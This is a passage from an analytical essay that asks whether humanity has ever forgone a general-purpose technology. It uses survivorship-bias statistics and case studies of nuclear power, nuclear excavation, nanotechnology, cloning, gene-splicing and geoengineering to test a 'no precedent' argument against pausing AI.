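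## What zero cases in twenty-four show when stopped technologies go unrecorded

Nobody has followed a full set of candidate technologies forward from the start, so the no-precedent claim rests on technologies that historians already know about. *Economic Transformations* lists twenty-four technologies, none of which was forgone. How strong this evidence is depends on how many stopped technologies could have entered the historical record. The usual example of this problem, called survivorship bias, comes from wartime aviation.

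### Wald's bombers

During the Second World War, the American military was inclined to add protection to the parts of its planes that had the most hits when they returned from combat. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, assumed that enemy fire hit all parts of a plane about equally. If returning planes had few holes in some part, planes hit there had probably not returned, which meant that part was vulnerable.

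That account comes from Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis, who published it decades later. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman finds that popular versions add a good deal to it. In the best-known one, Wald tells the generals to armour the engines, but his memoranda contain no advice on what to armour.

The memoranda do contain a method, and the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted them as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980). In one example, 400 planes set out and 380 return. Of those, 320 have no hits and 60 have between one and five. An analyst who saw only the returning planes would find 60 that were damaged but had still made it home, and might conclude that damage was harmless.

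Wald knew that twenty planes were missing. He assumed that enemy fire had brought down all of them, so eighty planes had been hit and a quarter of those were lost. If every hit is equally dangerous, each one has about a 15 per cent chance of bringing the plane down. He then assumed only that later hits are at least as dangerous as earlier ones, and worked out limits on the chances instead of exact values.

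Fe (2022), in *Gone with the Planes*, sees this as a forerunner of what the economist Charles Manski calls partial identification. When the data cannot determine a number, the analyst states assumptions about the missing data and calculates the range of values that remain possible. The same approach works for technologies, but with less information, because nobody knows how many would-be general-purpose technologies there have been, whereas Wald knew how many planes had taken off.

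### How a stopped technology drops out of the record

Historians could define general-purpose technologies by their potential, which would not exclude those stopped early. They would still have trouble finding such cases, because a stopped technology has few users or none.

Researchers who study how inventions spread usually start from the people who adopted one. Rogers (1983), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, complains that a successful invention leaves a rate of adoption to study afterwards, while an unsuccessful one leaves little that is easy to study. Researchers also tend to choose inventions that are spreading fast, and agencies that promote inventions pay for much of the research. The field had produced more than 3,000 publications by then, yet Rogers says it had failed to study programmes designed to stop the spread of inventions, such as drugs or cigarettes. If researchers neglected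 campaigns against such common products, they would hardly have noticed a campaign against something that never left the laboratory.

Historians of technology have long known of a similar problem. Bauer (2013), in *Failed innovations*, cites a 1959 article in which Howard Mumford Jones asked the field to pay more attention to failures, arguing that a history based only on successes makes technical change look like a straight, rational path. Others repeated the request for decades, but few scholars took it up before the late 1980s. Coopersmith, in *The Elephant in the Room*, likewise finds that historians have concentrated on what worked and neglected the alternatives that were not pursued.

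Bauer returned to the subject in *Verborgene Flops* (Forschung & Lehre, 2021), where he writes that attempts at innovation normally fail and that people usually forget the failures sooner or later. At best, they remember the spectacular or recent cases, such as Germany's magnetic-levitation train, the Transrapid. Companies have little interest in opening their archives to someone who wants to study their flops.

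Even research on failed innovations misses technologies that were stopped early. Bauer counts an innovation as failed only if it reached the real world and then disappeared without earning back the money invested. One of his cases is the Itera, a plastic bicycle launched in 1982 that was sturdy and comfortable but so ugly that nobody wanted it. His collection would not include a device that a government halted at the laboratory stage.

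About twenty French researchers are building a database of innovations abandoned since the late nineteenth century, according to CNRS News, which quotes an estimate that industry expects seven to nine innovations in ten to fail. Its examples include disposable underwear and pickle-flavoured toothpaste. Such failures are not evidence of how often people stop important technologies, because these products were not banned and would not have reshaped an economy. But there are so many of them that a technology people deliberately stopped can easily be mistaken for another product that did not sell.

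Governments also deliberately keep some inventions out of the record. In the United States, if the head of a government agency decides that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order. While the order is in force, the patent office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent (Federal Register, 2025). The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives a total of 6,471 orders in effect at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. The office imposed 356 new ones that year, up from 125 the year before. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that officials had not released their current criteria, so outsiders could not tell how far the system reached.

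Gross, of Duke University, studied the American secrecy orders of the Second World War, which the patent office imposed on more than 11,000 applications, including ones for radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. He finds that the orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. They also restricted commercial use and impeded later inventions that would have built on the secret ones, and the companies affected shifted their patenting to other fields until at least 1960. These effects would be hard to detect in patent studies, because inventors do not cite patents they cannot read.

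The secrecy orders are good evidence that a state can hide thousands of inventions at once, but very weak evidence that it gives them up. Armies used radar throughout the war, the patent office lifted most of the orders when the war ended, and an American order does not stop an inventor in another country.

The hardest cases to find are those in which the research never began, because nobody can list the discoveries it would have led to. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, argues that bans affect research and commercial development more than the technologies themselves. Most researchers work openly, try to obey the law and need funding, and companies avoid products that might land them in court. Decades of prohibition, for example, drastically reduced scientific research into recreational drugs, even though production and use are still widespread. Research on psychedelics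 has only recently begun to recover.

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas reports that England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Historians can recognise this gap because other countries had such mills. If people everywhere had shared the English belief, historians would have had no country to compare England with.

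A stopped technology can also go unrecorded because it later came back. Places Journal's *Extinct*, drawing on the historian David Edgerton, points out that very few technologies disappear completely and that many lie dormant until circumstances change. The microwave oven lay dormant for commercial reasons. Raytheon launched a 2,000-dollar model the size of a refrigerator in 1947 and gave up after some years, but smaller and cheaper ovens became popular from the 1980s. If governments had halted a general-purpose technology for thirty years and then relented, it would now be on the list as not forgone. The list is therefore little evidence of how often people have managed long delays.

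### Misread motives and exaggerated bans

Maas lists many technologies that people delayed or abandoned, and warns that the list may be an undercount because it covers only publicly documented cases. People remember dangerous weapons that someone built better than those that nobody built, which tend to end up as "obscure footnotes". He compares this with the "anthropic shadow", the idea that people underestimate how often extinction-level disasters happen because nobody survives one to record it.

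Maas also thinks that historians and others misread why governments abandon technologies. When a government drops a promising technology because of its risks or on moral grounds, later observers tend to assume that the technology would never have worked, and that the government would have raced to build it if it had. They effectively count it as a technology that failed rather than one that someone stopped.

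This mistake is easy to make because failure is partly a matter of judgement. Gooday argues in *Re-writing the "book of blots"* that people attribute failure to a technology according to social criteria, and that it is not inherent in the technology itself. According to Places Journal, Lewis Mumford complained that "survival was taken as the proof of fitness". Someone who reasons this way about technologies will also take a technology's absence as proof that it was no good.

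But Maas accepts that in some of his cases, the people in charge do seem to have stopped because they thought the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant. Critics of the no-precedent claim therefore cannot count every cancelled project as an example of restraint.

The record is also biased in the opposite direction, because people repeat good stories about dramatic bans. Sandberg calls two favourite examples of successful restraint, the Ottoman ban on printing and the Chinese bans on overseas trade, "highly debatable". A critic who collects such stories without checking them will count some technologies as stopped when they were not.

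Dramatic bans are well known, which also gives defenders of the no-precedent claim a good argument. In modern times, a worldwide decision to forgo a technology would probably require treaties, speeches and public disputes with the people who stood to lose money. It is unlikely that many such decisions have gone unrecorded.

Even when a decision to stop a technology is on record, historians must also realise that the technology would have become general-purpose, which economists find difficult to judge even for technologies in use. Suppose, purely for illustration, that nine in ten worldwide decisions to stop such a technology left a clear record, and that historians recognised the potential of one in ten of the recorded technologies. They would then identify 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 per cent, of the lost general-purpose technologies. Historians can therefore miss most of these technologies even when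 the decisions to stop them are well documented.

### The calculation if nothing is missing

It helps to begin with the case most favourable to the no-precedent claim, in which historians would have recorded every general-purpose technology that people stopped. Treat the twenty-four as independent trials with the same chance p of ending in a forgone technology. The probability of a clean record is then

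(1 − p)²⁴

If p is 5 per cent, a clean record has a probability of about 29 per cent, so it would be no great surprise. If p is 20 per cent, the probability is about half of one per cent. Statisticians often quote a 95 per cent upper bound, which here is the value of p that makes a clean record just 5 per cent likely:

1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

By this standard, the record rules out any chance above about 11.7 per cent.

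Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen in the next trial as (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of times it has happened in n trials. With no forgone technologies in twenty-four, this is 1/26, or a little under 4 per cent. The rule assumes that every probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the first trial. With no trials, it therefore gives one half, which few people would accept as a starting estimate of the chance of forgoing a general-purpose technology.

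Even if the list were complete, it could not show that forgoing a general-purpose technology is impossible, only that it is uncommon. That would still be useful to someone arguing against a pause.

Wald's example shows how badly this calculation can mislead when cases are missing. The sixty damaged planes on the airfield had all survived, and the same formula applied to zero losses in sixty gives an upper bound of about 5 per cent on the chance of losing a plane that is hit. With the twenty missing planes included, the actual share lost was 25 per cent.

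### Adding the recognition rate

To account for stopped technologies missing from the record, let s be the chance that a would-be general-purpose technology is stopped early, and let v, the recognition rate, be the share of those stopped that people later recognise as lost general-purpose technologies. No one has measured s or v, so the values below are illustrative.

Imagine 100 would-be general-purpose technologies, with s = 0.3 and v = 0.1. People stop thirty of them, and historians later recognise three of the thirty. The other seventy spread and are easy to see. The record therefore contains 73 technologies, of which three, or about 4 per cent, were forgone. The true figure is 30 per cent. In general, the forgone share of the recorded cases is

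sv / (sv + 1 − s)

This assumes that historians notice every general-purpose technology that spreads. If they miss some of those too, v is how likely they are to recognise a stopped technology relative to one that spread.

The record of twenty-four puts an upper bound of 11.7 per cent on the forgone share, as before. Setting the formula equal to 0.117 and solving for s gives the bound on the chance that really matters:

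s = 0.117 / (0.117 + 0.883v)

The middle column of the table gives this bound for several recognition rates. The last column shows how many times more probable a clean record is if people never stop would-be general-purpose technologies (s = 0) than if they stop three in ten (s = 0.3).

| Recognition rate v | 95% upper bound on s | How strongly a clean record favours s = 0 over s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
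| 1 | 11.7% | About 5,200 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 21% | About 106 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0 | None | 1 to 1 |

If historians recognise every stopped technology, a clean record is overwhelming evidence against s = 0.3, the hypothesis that people stop three general-purpose technologies in ten. If historians recognise only one stopped technology in ten, the evidence is slight, because the record would be clean more than a third of the time even if s were 0.3. The evidence reaches 20 to 1 only if v, the share of stopped technologies that historians recognise, is at least about 0.31. Anyone who rests a case against pausing on the list of twenty-four therefore needs a reason to think that historians would recognise at least three in ten of the general-purpose technologies that people stopped.

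They have no such reason if they use a definition that requires wide use, because v is then zero. With a definition based on potential, v depends on the technology. It would probably have been very low for the computer and higher for nanotechnology, whose potential people saw early.

Even if historians recognise only a tenth of stopped technologies (v = 0.1), the list is good evidence that people do not stop nearly all would-be general-purpose technologies. If people stopped nine in ten, the probability that none of the twenty-four listed technologies had been stopped would be about one in five million at that recognition rate.

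A low recognition rate also does not show that stopping is common. The 57 per cent in the table is an upper limit, and an actual rate of 1 per cent would fit the record better. At v = 0, a clean record is equally probable whatever the value of s, so the list gives no reason to raise or lower an estimate of s.

Suppose that someone initially thinks s = 0 is ten times as likely as s = 0.3, perhaps because they know how strongly companies and states compete. If historians recognise every stopped technology, finding zero cases in twenty-four should raise those odds to about 52,000 to 1. At v = 0.1, it should raise them to only 27 to 1, and at v = 0 they should stay at 10 to 1. This person can still think that restraint is rare, but has to defend that view with evidence other than the list.

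### Counting the attempts

So far the calculation counts every technology on the list as a test of whether people can stop one, even though nobody may have tried to stop some of them. The chance s is the chance that a technology meets a serious worldwide effort to stop it, multiplied by the chance that such an effort succeeds. People debating a pause mostly want to know the chance of success.

The two chances can be very different. Suppose that one would-be general-purpose technology in twelve meets a serious effort to stop it, and that half of these efforts succeed. Then s is only about 4 per cent. Even if historians recognised every stopped technology, there would be a 36 per cent chance of finding none in twenty-four cases. Zero cases in twenty-four is therefore quite compatible with efforts that succeed half the time.

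Few of the twenty-four technologies seem to have faced any such effort. When people began to domesticate plants, no group could have organised a worldwide refusal, or even known that the rest of the world existed. The same is true of writing, bronze and iron.

Sandberg reviews many attempts to control technology, and most of the international ones concern weapons. He discusses agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological arms, blinding lasers and military weather modification, as well as campaigns against recreational drugs and human cloning. None of these is among the twenty-four. His other examples are mostly national, such as Canada's long ban on margarine and the American attempt to limit strong encryption.

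The aeroplane and biotechnology are the most likely candidates on the list for a serious effort to forgo a technology. Sandberg mentions early proposals for global agreements to contain the destructive power of aviation, and biologists suspended some gene-splicing experiments in 1974. Neither group was trying to eliminate the technology, so it is generous to count both as such efforts.

Take two as an illustrative figure anyway. If both efforts failed, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is

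1 − √0.05 ≈ 0.78

Two failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 78 per cent, and the actual limit is higher still because a successful effort might have kept the technology off the list. Laplace's rule would give the next effort a one in four chance of success. Neither number is a forecast for AI, because two cases are far too few to estimate the success rate with much precision.

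Including local bans, protests by workers and lobbying by threatened industries would add many cases, many of them failures. But a ban in one kingdom could not have stopped a technology worldwide even if everyone there had obeyed it, so its failure is weak evidence about what a worldwide effort would achieve.

Defenders of the no-precedent claim can reply that the lack of attempts is informative. If nobody seriously tried to stop twenty-two of the twenty-four technologies, people apparently do not often want to give up technologies this useful, or do not see the danger in time. This is a fair reason to forecast that governments will not seriously try to stop AI, but it does not show whether they would succeed if they tried.

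### Twenty-four cases that depend on one another

Many of the twenty-four technologies are closely related, but all of these figures are calculated as if they were independent. The internet needs computers, and computers need electricity. If people had stopped electricity, neither of the others would exist, and historians would have no reason to miss them. That one decision would have removed at least three entries from the list. The list therefore contains fewer than twenty-four separate tests, all from lines of development that nobody stopped.

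The number of independent cases is hard to estimate. If the twenty-four carry as much information as eight independent cases, the upper bound on the forgone share rises from 11.7 to about 31 per cent if every forgone technology was recorded, and to about 48 per cent if only half were. Some scholars accept only three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution, and for three independent cases the bound is about 63 per cent even with complete records. The choice of eight is arbitrary, but any allowance for this kind of dependence loosens the limits in the table.

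The calculation also assumes that every technology had the same chance of being stopped, although the technologies span some eleven thousand years. That chance must have been close to zero before distant societies could communicate, and it may have risen since governments gained the means to make and monitor international agreements. An average over the whole period mostly reflects centuries when a worldwide decision was impossible. The recent entries are more relevant to AI, but there are only a handful.

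The count is also less informative if the technologies spread for the same reason. Suppose all the modern entries spread because rival states and companies each feared falling behind. Ten such technologies would be closer to one observation repeated ten times than to ten independent ones. They could still support a confident forecast for AI if the same rivalry applies to it just as strongly. The forecast would then depend on evidence about the rivalry, and it would matter little whether the list had ten entries or twenty-four.

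## Stopped or slowed technologies that might have become general-purpose

The no-precedent claim allows no exceptions, so one confirmed counterexample would refute it, however the arithmetic of the twenty-four comes out. Critics have proposed several candidates, most often nuclear power. Four questions decide whether a candidate counts:

1. Could engineers have built it?
2. Did people choose to stop it, or did it fail by itself?
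3. Did the whole world stop, with no plan to start again?
4. Did evidence from the time suggest that most of an economy would come to use it?

The fourth question requires evidence from the time because admirers of a stopped technology can imagine as many uses for it as they like.

### What people expected of nuclear power

In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations that atomic energy should serve agriculture and medicine and bring electricity to places short of it. Ruttan (2006) writes in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* that this speech committed the United States to a much more active role in commercial nuclear power. A year later Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". The US government also paid for a nuclear merchant ship and for years of work on a nuclear-powered bomber.

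So people at the time expected reactors to do many jobs. Most uses other than making electricity had little success, for reasons unrelated to bans. The ship sailed but cost more to run than its oil-burning rivals. The bomber never flew on nuclear power, partly because its crew's shielding was so heavy.

That left power stations. Ruttan reports that seven prototype commercial plants were running in 1962, using various coolants and moderators (the materials that slow neutrons). By the mid-1960s the industry had stopped experimenting and settled on two water-cooled designs. Electricity companies assumed that a reactor "was just another way to boil water", so they did little nuclear research of their own.

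If the companies were right, it is hard to see nuclear power as general-purpose in its own right. A factory owner cannot tell whether electricity came from uranium or coal, and has no reason to rearrange the factory around the difference. Ruttan nevertheless classes nuclear power as general-purpose. His history covers the bomb, the submarine reactor and the first power stations, but he names no industry that reorganised around reactors. In an earlier paper, Ruttan lists "nuclear energy and electric power" as a single general-purpose technology, which suggests that the pair is general-purpose mostly because of electricity. He credits electric utilities with close to half of American productivity growth between the early 1920s and the late 1950s, when reactors supplied almost none of their power.

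*Review article*, an assessment of Ruttan's book in *The Economics of Peace and Security Journal*, criticizes the whole project and judges the research too casual to support the book's conclusions. Ruttan's label is therefore weak evidence that slowing nuclear power meant slowing a general-purpose technology.

### Why American reactors became so expensive

In the mid-1970s the American nuclear industry seemed ready for rapid growth, because the oil crisis had made its main rivals look unreliable. By the end of the decade the expansion had stopped. Ruttan calls this completely unexpected and attributes it to worries about safety, health and the environment.

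*Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, describes how worries about nuclear power led to higher costs. AI Impacts is a research group that studies past technologies partly for lessons that might apply to AI. In the early 1960s, local protesters got a company to cancel a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco. Similar protests elsewhere grew into national organisations, but these never defeated nuclear power outright in national politics, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

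Safety regulators did much more to stop nuclear power. They kept adding rules, sometimes when a plant was half built, so builders had to redo finished work. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The United States has completed only two reactors begun after 1978, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where construction started in 2013.

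It is hard to say whether this was a choice, and Heninger is unsure. Regulators may have had no reason to care whether anyone built reactors, or activists may have pushed for costly rules to stop reactors from being built. The industry also faced slower growth in electricity demand after 1973 and high interest rates, which are especially harmful to a technology whose cost is mostly construction. Ruttan says that engineering and cost considerations largely explain why the reactors of the 1960s were no longer commercially viable in the United States.

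South Korea is the best evidence that the high costs of nuclear reactors were not physically necessary. Heninger's figures show construction costs rising in most countries since 1970. South Korea is the exception, and it has built reactors for about a quarter of the American price.

Italy and Germany explicitly chose to give up nuclear power. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had shut all four of its plants by 1990. A later government tried to return to nuclear power, but 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan in 2011. That same year, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany decided to close its remaining reactors, and it shut the last of them in 2023.

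### What countries gave up

Heninger's estimate of what the United States loses starts from a price of 150 dollars per megawatt-hour for new nuclear electricity, of which construction makes up about 80 per cent, or 120 dollars. At South Korean costs, construction would fall to 30 dollars and the total to 60. He settles on a price about 20 dollars below coal and roughly level with natural gas, then asks what would happen if reactors took over a fifth of American supply.

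| Fuel that reactors replace | Cheaper electricity, per year | Climate damage avoided, per year | Early deaths avoided, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 16 billion dollars | About 30 billion dollars | About 20,000 |
| Natural gas | Little or nothing | About 20 billion dollars | About 2,000 |

The coal row is generous because it assumes that reactors would replace nearly all the remaining coal power, which supplied only about a fifth of American electricity by 2022. Both rows also depend on Americans learning to build reactors as cheaply as South Koreans do.

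For Germany, Heninger cites Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, who studied the closure of roughly half the country's reactors. They estimated that the closures added 1.6 billion dollars a year in operating costs, 1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution. They put the benefits, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, at about 0.2 billion dollars a year. The Italian figure is less trustworthy because it comes from a government that was trying to persuade people to build new reactors. That government said in 2008 that abandoning reactors had cost the country more than 50 billion euros.

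These are serious losses, above all in lives, but they are small compared with what a country would lose by doing without electricity or computers. Making every megawatt-hour in the United States 20 dollars cheaper would save about 80 billion dollars a year, or roughly 0.3 per cent of national output.

That comparison is a little unfair, because most of a general-purpose technology's value comes from later inventions. Gas lamps could do the job of the first electric lights, and an economist who measured only the saving on lighting would have missed the value of electric factories. Perhaps very cheap nuclear power would have led to new industries too. But the engineer Jack Devanney, in one of the more optimistic estimates that Heninger cites, puts nuclear power at 30 to 40 dollars per megawatt-hour under better regulation, compared with 50 for coal. Changing how factories or cities work would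 take a larger drop than that.

### Whether American rules slowed reactors everywhere

Heninger thinks the American rules held back nuclear research around the world. He argues that most innovation in an industry comes from a few places, and that when regulation ruins one of them, the work usually doesn't move abroad. Other countries can copy a finished technology much more easily than invent the next version. He points out that countries building reactors today still use designs from before 1970.

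AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes one way a technology could be stopped or slowed. Manufacturers normally learn as they produce more, so costs fall by a steady fraction each time total output doubles. Nuclear plants followed this pattern until about 1970. After that, regulation and public opposition led companies to build fewer plants and try fewer small experiments, so they learned more slowly how to build plants cheaply and safely. Nuclear power then looked expensive next to its rivals, which gave people another reason not to build it.

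The dates don't fit Heninger's account very well. According to Ruttan, experimentation had ended by the mid-1960s, several years before costs began to rise, so the industry had narrowed its choice of designs before regulation could. Other countries also continued with nuclear power. France got 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors at the time of the case study. Russia and India have kept working on fast reactors, which can make new fuel as they run, and a Chinese gas-cooled reactor went into commercial service in 2023. American regulation probably slowed the field, but nobody has measured by how much.

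Barnett and colleagues instead attribute the restraint to cheap substitutes. The losses in Germany and the United States broadly support this explanation, at least on cost. Submarines, which the Mechanize essay doesn't mention, support it too. A reactor has no good substitute under water because oil-burning engines need air, and the large naval powers kept building nuclear submarines while civilian orders dried up.

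Their argument has two weaknesses. First, the rivals' prices are low partly because of the restraint, since reactor builders lost decades of learning while coal plants and gas turbines kept improving. Second, cheap substitutes made restraint easier but don't explain every country's decision. Italy had little fuel of its own, yet it refused nuclear power for decades and bought electricity from abroad, including from France.

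### How much nuclear power the world still builds

The third question is easiest to answer for nuclear power, because the world as a whole never gave it up. Reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026 Full Document* (2026), an industry publication. Their share of the world's electricity fell from about 17 per cent in the mid-1990s to 9 per cent in 2025 because total supply grew faster. Construction began on eleven reactors in 2025, nine of them in China and two in Russia.

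The *World Nuclear Industry Status Report*, which is much more sceptical about the industry, has almost the same figure for output. According to Hangül's *Elektrikte yenilenebilir üretim küreselde nükleeri geçti* (2026), the report counts 73 reactors under construction in mid-2026, against a peak of 234 in the late 1970s. According to LB.ua's *Атомного ренесансу не існує є лише Китай та росія* (2026), a Ukrainian blog post on the same report, operators started up 104 reactors and closed 106 from 2006 to 2025. China started up 53 of them and closed none, so the rest of the world ended up with 55 fewer.

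More countries seem to be changing their minds about nuclear power. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, counted nearly 90 gigawatts of nuclear capacity under construction in 17 countries in July 2026, the most in over 35 years. It also counted more than 50 countries with nuclear plans or an interest in new reactors, and allAfrica's *Nigeria Among Over 50 Countries Eyeing Nuclear Power Development* (2026) includes Italy among them. World Nuclear News' *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (2026) reports that the agency expects the energy crisis following the war in the Middle East to strengthen this trend. In one IEA scenario the nuclear share reaches 11 per cent by 2050, although Investing News Network's *IEA Boosts Nuclear Outlook Amid Hormuz Energy Shock* (2026) notes that the agency does not treat its scenarios as forecasts.

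Nuclear power therefore isn't a forgone technology. For as long as forty years, some countries refused it and others made it too expensive to build, while the rest continued with it. It would be a counterexample to the different and much weaker claim that countries always adopt a valuable technology.

### Digging with nuclear explosives

Nuclear explosions can also move earth, and work on this use did stop worldwide. From 1961 to 1973 the American government carried out 27 tests under Project Plowshare, a programme to find civilian uses for nuclear explosions. One test in 1962 left a crater nearly 400 metres wide in the Nevada desert. Planners wanted to blast out a harbour in Alaska and a second canal across Central America. Three later tests freed natural gas from rock in New Mexico and Colorado, but the gas was slightly radioactive and no company sold it.

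The Soviet Union set off more than 120 nuclear explosions for civilian purposes between 1965 and 1988, with uses that included putting out burning gas wells and hollowing out underground storage. No country is known to have carried out such an explosion since.

Choice had a good deal to do with this. Alaskans and many scientists opposed the harbour, and the partial test ban treaty of 1963 outlawed any explosion that spread radioactive debris across a border, which made large canals very hard to dig legally. A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear explosions, though it has not entered into force. But the economics were also poor, as the unsold gas shows, and nobody can say whether the programmes would have survived without the treaties.

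The case that civil nuclear explosions would have become a general-purpose technology is weak. Nearly every use on the planners' long list involves breaking or moving rock, and diggers and ordinary explosives can do most of that work, though more slowly. Sandberg mentions Plowshare only in passing, as a use for a device whose obvious purpose was war. Civil nuclear explosions show that the world can stop a working technology for decades, but not that it has stopped one that most of the economy would have used.

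### Machines that build with molecules

Molecular nanotechnology presents the reverse difficulty, because its general use would be obvious if it worked. In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed tiny machines that would hold reactive molecules and join them in a programmed order, so that a desktop factory could make almost any solid object from cheap chemicals. This is far more ambitious than the work on very small structures that put nanotechnology on the list of twenty-four and accounts for most of its patents.

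J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who worked in the field, argues in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018) that other scientists ended Drexler's programme. By his account, the American government offered large sums for nanotechnology around 2000, and chemists and materials scientists relabelled their existing research to get the money. He says they then attacked Drexler's original idea because it threatened their funding and reputations.

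The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected on technical grounds, arguing that Drexler's machines could not control single atoms as proposed. Their "fingers" would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit into the space where the reaction happens and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that his machines needed no such fingers, and that living cells already build proteins with molecular machinery. The US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or how accurately such machines would work, and it recommended experiments.

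Cells show that some kind of molecular manufacturing is possible, but not that Drexler's kind is. Hall, who had a stake in the research that lost out, could be right about the politics but wrong about the technology. Ruttan, who had no such stake, wrote in 2006 that he found it hard to separate solid assessment from hype about nanotechnology.

Even on Hall's account, this would be an odd example of forgoing a technology. No government decided to leave molecular factories unbuilt, though a few people, notably the software engineer Bill Joy in a 2000 essay, called for a deliberate stop. Scientists competing for grants weren't choosing on behalf of humanity, and researchers in other countries were free to try building the factories. Without a demonstration that the machines would work, nobody can tell whether a general-purpose technology was lost.

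### Human cloning and the editing of embryos

Human cloning became a practical possibility after scientists in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep, a clone of an adult animal, in 1997. Most countries condemned or banned it within a few years. No one has shown that they produced a living human clone. Scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, which suggested that human cloning could be done, though with many failed pregnancies.

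Sandberg thinks the bans have held simply because very few people want a clone. Barnett and colleagues answer that one generation is too short a test.

Their reply is stronger than it first sounds. A child cloned in 2000 would only now be starting a career. Even if a government had secretly cloned its best engineers then, its rivals would not yet have felt the effect, so nobody has had to resist the temptation to catch up. But waiting longer would not make cloning a counterexample to the no-precedent claim, because people have suggested few uses for it, and ordinary reproduction serves most of those well enough.

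Germline editing, which changes an embryo's genes so that its descendants inherit the change, could more plausibly have wide effects. Sandberg notes that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane was writing about genetic engineering as a way to improve human health in 1923. If parents could choose to have more capable children, this would eventually affect every occupation. This is still speculative, because traits such as intelligence depend on thousands of genes and nobody knows how to edit them all safely.

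The restraint is also less complete than it is for cloning. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and scientific bodies around the world condemned him. Governments have held back heritable editing but allowed the technology to spread to other uses. Doctors use the same editing tool on patients' own cells, making changes that children do not inherit, and regulators in Britain and the United States approved one such treatment for sickle-cell disease in 2023.

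### The gene-splicing moratorium

Gene splicing, a much older technique than gene editing, is the clearest case of a pause on something that later became important. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have put DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause tumours, into bacteria. Berg and his colleagues worried that such bacteria might escape and infect people.

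The moratorium was voluntary, and researchers appear to have kept to it. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow. They agreed to replace the pause with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier experiments would require sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They also agreed that a few experiments should still not be done.

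The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. Some people distrusted the guidelines, and that summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months. The authorities began relaxing the rules in the late 1970s, as experience accumulated without accidents. Scientists made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American patients could buy it from 1982.

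Even before the pause, there was evidence that the technology could have broad uses. Scientists could see that bacteria might be used to make drugs, and Stanford University applied for a patent on the method in 1974. By 2006, Ruttan expected biotechnology to produce the most important new general-purpose technologies of the early twenty-first century.

Gene splicing passes the first and fourth questions, and scientists did stop by choice. But they stopped only certain experiments, and only for the months it took to work out safety rules. The pause shows that researchers in competing laboratories can hold back together for a short time, but it is not an example of a forgone general-purpose technology. It may also have been easier than most pauses because a small community of scientists, most of whom depended on public money, did nearly all the research.

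### Large value without generality

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has gathered cases of restraint more systematically than most such efforts. It looks for situations in which someone might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect them. A company that drops a profitable product because it might hurt strangers would count, but not one that drops a product because it might bankrupt the company.

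This definition is useful for studying whether norms and ethics can overcome greed, but poorly suited to finding forgone general-purpose technologies. A single country or company can resist a temptation while everyone else gives in, and the value can come from a single use. The condition about motives also creates problems. Many Italians who voted against nuclear power feared an accident near their homes, which would have affected them directly.

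AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It also lists plausible cases that the group has not investigated, including nanotechnology, human genetic engineering and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

Of the three, geoengineering, or deliberately changing the climate, has the largest estimated annual value. One method is to spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year by the middle of the century, at a cost of 1 to 10 billion. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments, so there is little evidence on safety, and opponents then cite that lack of evidence as a reason not to experiment.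 After a prominent researcher broke the taboo on discussing geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in two years, but publishing research is still far from deploying the technology.

Geoengineering would still not be general-purpose, because it would only cool the planet. Farmers, insurers and coastal cities would benefit, but it would lead them to invent few new products, and their inventions would not make the particles better at reflecting sunlight. It would therefore lack the feedback that economists saw in steam and electricity.

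Infection trials are even further from the definition of a general-purpose technology, because they are a method of testing vaccines and are useful only in medicine. AI Impacts estimates that using them earlier could have saved between 100,000 and a million lives, and trillions of dollars, during the covid pandemic.

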